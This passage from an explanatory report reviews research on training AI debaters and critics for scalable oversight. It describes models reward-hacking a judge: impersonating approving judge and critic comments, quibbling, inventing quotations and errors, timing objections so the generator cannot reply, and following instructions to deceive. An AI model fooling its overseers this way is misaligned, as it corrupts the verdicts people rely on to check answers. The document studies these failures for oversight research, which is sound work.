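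*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work and also applies it to debate. It treats consistency as a preference for the behavior that, taken as a whole, is most likely under a pretrained model. This preference helps keep a model from overfitting a few labeled examples. The argument depends on the pretrained model being a good guide to the data, so the preference offers little protection where that model is systematically wrong.

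*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains several models together, using a score much like that of Qiu and colleagues. The models answer in sequence, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model's score is how much its own answer raises the probability that the model gives to the reference. Accuracy on three sets of math problems rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

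Here, by contrast, a high score leads to a smaller training update. As the formulas stand, each update makes a model's own answer more likely, and the answers that least predict the final one get the largest updates. This seems to reinforce the answers that the method is supposed to correct, so it isn't clear how the score produces the gain. The last model also receives the earlier answers, so a mistake can spread through the sequence and become the reference for every model.

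## What happens when models are trained on a protocol instead of only prompted?

In most of the debates and discussions described so far, researchers prompted the models but did not train them for the task. A prompted model keeps its existing habits, which may include giving the answer it believes. If it argues honestly, the protocol may have little to do with it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, each receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. As training continues, the model's behavior depends more on what earns reward and less on the instructions in its prompt.

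Suppose a developer trains model B on questions like the tribunal one and rewards it whenever the judge accepts its answer. Early on, B occasionally writes that "every housing lawyer knows" its answer is right. If the judge accepts answers with this phrase slightly more often, B will learn to use it more and more, for wrong answers as well as right ones. This is *reward hacking*, earning more reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated instead of doing the task better. *Judge hacking*, mentioned earlier, is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors.

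Without an answer key, judge hacking is hard to notice because it raises the reward just as real improvement does. Say B gets 67 of 100 questions right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After some training, B gets 70 right, and the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge now accepts 93 answers, up from 70, but B has only three more right answers. The Matthews coefficient, which measures how well the verdicts track the truth, has dropped from 0.61 to 0.33.

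### From trained debaters to a trained critic

An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. The researchers trained the debaters with a version of Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, and trained the judge to be well calibrated. One of the researchers said in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, that the judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. With the new judge, debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

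Those debaters had to defend assigned answers about a hidden text. In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues instead trained a model to solve math problems that the judge could see in full. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so the capability gap came from the training itself.

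The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- *Judge alone.* The model writes a solution, and its reward is the share of eight verdicts that call the final answer correct.
- *Debate.* A critic comments on the solution before the judge decides. The critic earns whatever share of the verdicts the generator, the model that wrote the solution, doesn't.
- *Answer key.* The reward depends on whether the final answer is right. This gives a rough upper limit for the other two.

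In debate, the same model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. The critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and was penalized for exceeding the limit. In the first two conditions, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

### A slightly higher peak and a steadier judge

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between the other two:

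(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't simply stop training at that point.

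The transcripts show how the model fooled the judge when there was no critic. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 next. The correct total is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type some of the others before it arrives. The judge accepted the model's solution, which included approving comments written as if by the judge and by a critic who wasn't there.

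Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A trick like this can spread quickly because it works on any problem, whereas a mathematical skill may help with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, models learned to win the judge's approval on new problems more easily than they learned to solve them.

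With a critic present, the generator didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic also caught mistakes. In one case, the generator derived a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one at that limit. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

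In a preliminary test, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, without any criticism of either, and rewarded the one it judged better. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution. This isn't quite double consultancy, because the two solutions came from the same model and could both be wrong, but it suggests that a second solution is a poor substitute for criticism of the first.

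The evidence comes from only three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the generator. The runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how soon hacking would begin at the lower rate. Slower learning could account for part of debate's stability.

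### The honest broker learns to quibble

Most of the debate runs used the "Honest Broker" prompt, which tells the critic to confirm a correct solution and, if the solution is wrong, to explain the one error that changes the answer. The alternative prompt asks for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. It tells a critic that can't find a mistake not to call the solution correct, but to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking.

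Kenton and colleagues saw the critic behave the same way under both prompts after training. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for the two prompts, and only one of the four debate runs used a different critic prompt, so the comparison rests mainly on reading transcripts.

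The critic's reward explains this: the critic gets little or nothing for confirming a correct solution, but 0.125 for a quibble that changes just one of the eight verdicts.

The judge's prompt gave it some protection by warning that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. The honest broker's prompt contained no such instructions, but the critic came to behave that way. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution had mishandled a special case where a term equals zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

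This protection failed in preliminary runs without a word limit. Critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words were enough here, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, some real mistakes are too subtle to explain in 150 words. The limit also addresses only one known bias, and a stronger critic might find others that it can exploit in a short message.

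### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on what the two players wrote. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped further. With the reply, the generator trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic.

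The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, which matches the results for prompted models, where later speeches rarely changed the verdict. Extra rounds seem to matter when the judge has little ability of its own. Slower learning is a less likely explanation for this result, because both versions are debates with two trained roles.

The arguments were not honest, however. When the judge was weak, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator replied in capital letters and attacked the critic. The accuracy of the generator's first solution improved anyway. A developer who wants only a good solver might accept this, since the debates stop once training is over, but it would be a serious problem for someone reading the debate to learn which answer to believe.

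### Rewards override bad instructions too

To test whether rewards could override an instruction to deceive, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started far below that of a generator with the usual prompt, but after training it reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to convince the judge than hiding a mistake.

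Training moved both models towards whatever the judge rewarded, so the generator abandoned its instruction to deceive and the critic abandoned its instruction to be honest. That is reassuring only where correct answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. When the researchers told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict and paired it with the weak judge, training didn't stop it from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge continued to believe them.

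Kenton and colleagues call the test mild because a model can easily unlearn behavior that comes from a prompt. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might keep that goal while behaving honestly for as long as honesty was rewarded.

### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the longer debates, the critic would first agree with the solution, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the generator could no longer respond. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

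It may seem odd that the solutions improved while the verdicts got worse. But training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, and this can survive even when the judge is wrong most of the time. For example:

| | Before the critic learns | After the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right solutions | 90% | 30% |
| Judge accepts wrong solutions | 40% | 5% |
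| Judge's accuracy, if 70% of solutions are right | 81% | about 50% |

In both columns, a right solution earns more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still pushes the generator to solve the problem. But the judge in the second column would not help anyone tell whether a particular solution is right.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments differ partly because the other team's model had nearly mastered its problems from the start, so the team handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Critique length may also matter. The other team's critic could write several hundred words, and the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit.

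### Does the critic need training?

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if a prompted critic were enough. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, investigated this without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then imitate a trained critic by choosing the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most, and a trained generator by choosing the solutions that scored best. With 20 replies to every critique, each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500, so the main experiment used only 28 questions.

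Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs but raised it by about 20 percentage points on grid puzzles. An ordinary prompted critic reduced these losses on programming and proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A reply from the generator improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

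The DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn worked no better than no critic, so they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of 20 solutions can only pick out behavior the model already shows fairly often. Over a long training run, a generator can discover rare tricks and use them in nearly every solution, as it did with impersonation, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the generator has started to exploit the ordinary one.

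One of their examples also shows how a critic can win with a bad argument for a correct verdict. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6. In the most successful critique, the critic said the true value was 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was right dropped to zero. The true value is 5, because reaching the first neighbor takes one move and reaching the second takes four more on average.

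### What reward could train models to collaborate?

The version of disagreement resolution that Jiang and colleagues tested relies on prompted models following their instructions. The honest broker's behavior suggests that models may soon stop following them during training. To train models for a collaborative protocol, a developer would need a reward that makes looking for the truth the best strategy.

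The most obvious candidate is to reward both models whenever the judge approves the final answer. This removes the incentive to defeat the other model, but also the incentive to object to a wrong answer that the judge is likely to accept. One judge in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues accepted almost every answer on which the consultants agreed, so two models trained with that judge would earn almost the full reward for agreeing on any answer. With a stricter judge, the models would learn to agree on whatever answer that judge finds most plausible, and the second model would help the first persuade the judge of it. In the tribunal case, that answer might well be 6 March, since the subtraction is easy to follow.

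The developer could instead reward each model when the judge chooses that model's first answer. A model that conceded would then lose its reward, so both models would learn never to concede, and the protocol would turn back into competitive debate.

Another option is to pay a critic a fixed amount for confirming a solution. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the critic's objections to wrong solutions and 20% of its objections to right ones, and the critic earns 1 for each objection that the judge accepts. With a payment of 0.45 for confirming, the critic's average rewards are:

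| | Solution is wrong | Solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Critic confirms | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The critic now does best by objecting to wrong solutions and confirming right ones. Any reward between 0.20 and 0.70 has this effect. In the DeepMind experiment, a critic that confirmed a correct solution could expect a reward close to zero, below this range, so it learned to object to nearly everything.

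But the range depends on the judge and changes during training. If the critic learns to bluff well enough that the judge accepts half of its false objections, a reward of 0.45 no longer encourages honesty, and if the judge accepts false objections as often as valid ones, no reward of any size will. The developer also needs questions with known answers to measure these rates. This kind of reward scheme therefore still relies on a judge who can tell good objections from bad ones, as competitive debate does. The only experimental evidence close to this idea is discouraging. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried debates that could end in a draw, and these did no better than training with the judge alone.

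Peer prediction would avoid the judge's biases, but it can reward mistakes that the models share. Rewarding right answers would avoid both problems, but only on questions with an answer key, and the developer would have to hope that the model learned to answer other questions correctly too.

Kenton and colleagues tested part of this approach by training only the critic, with access to the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing a weaker judge to the correct verdict, which is what a collaborative critic should do. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely.
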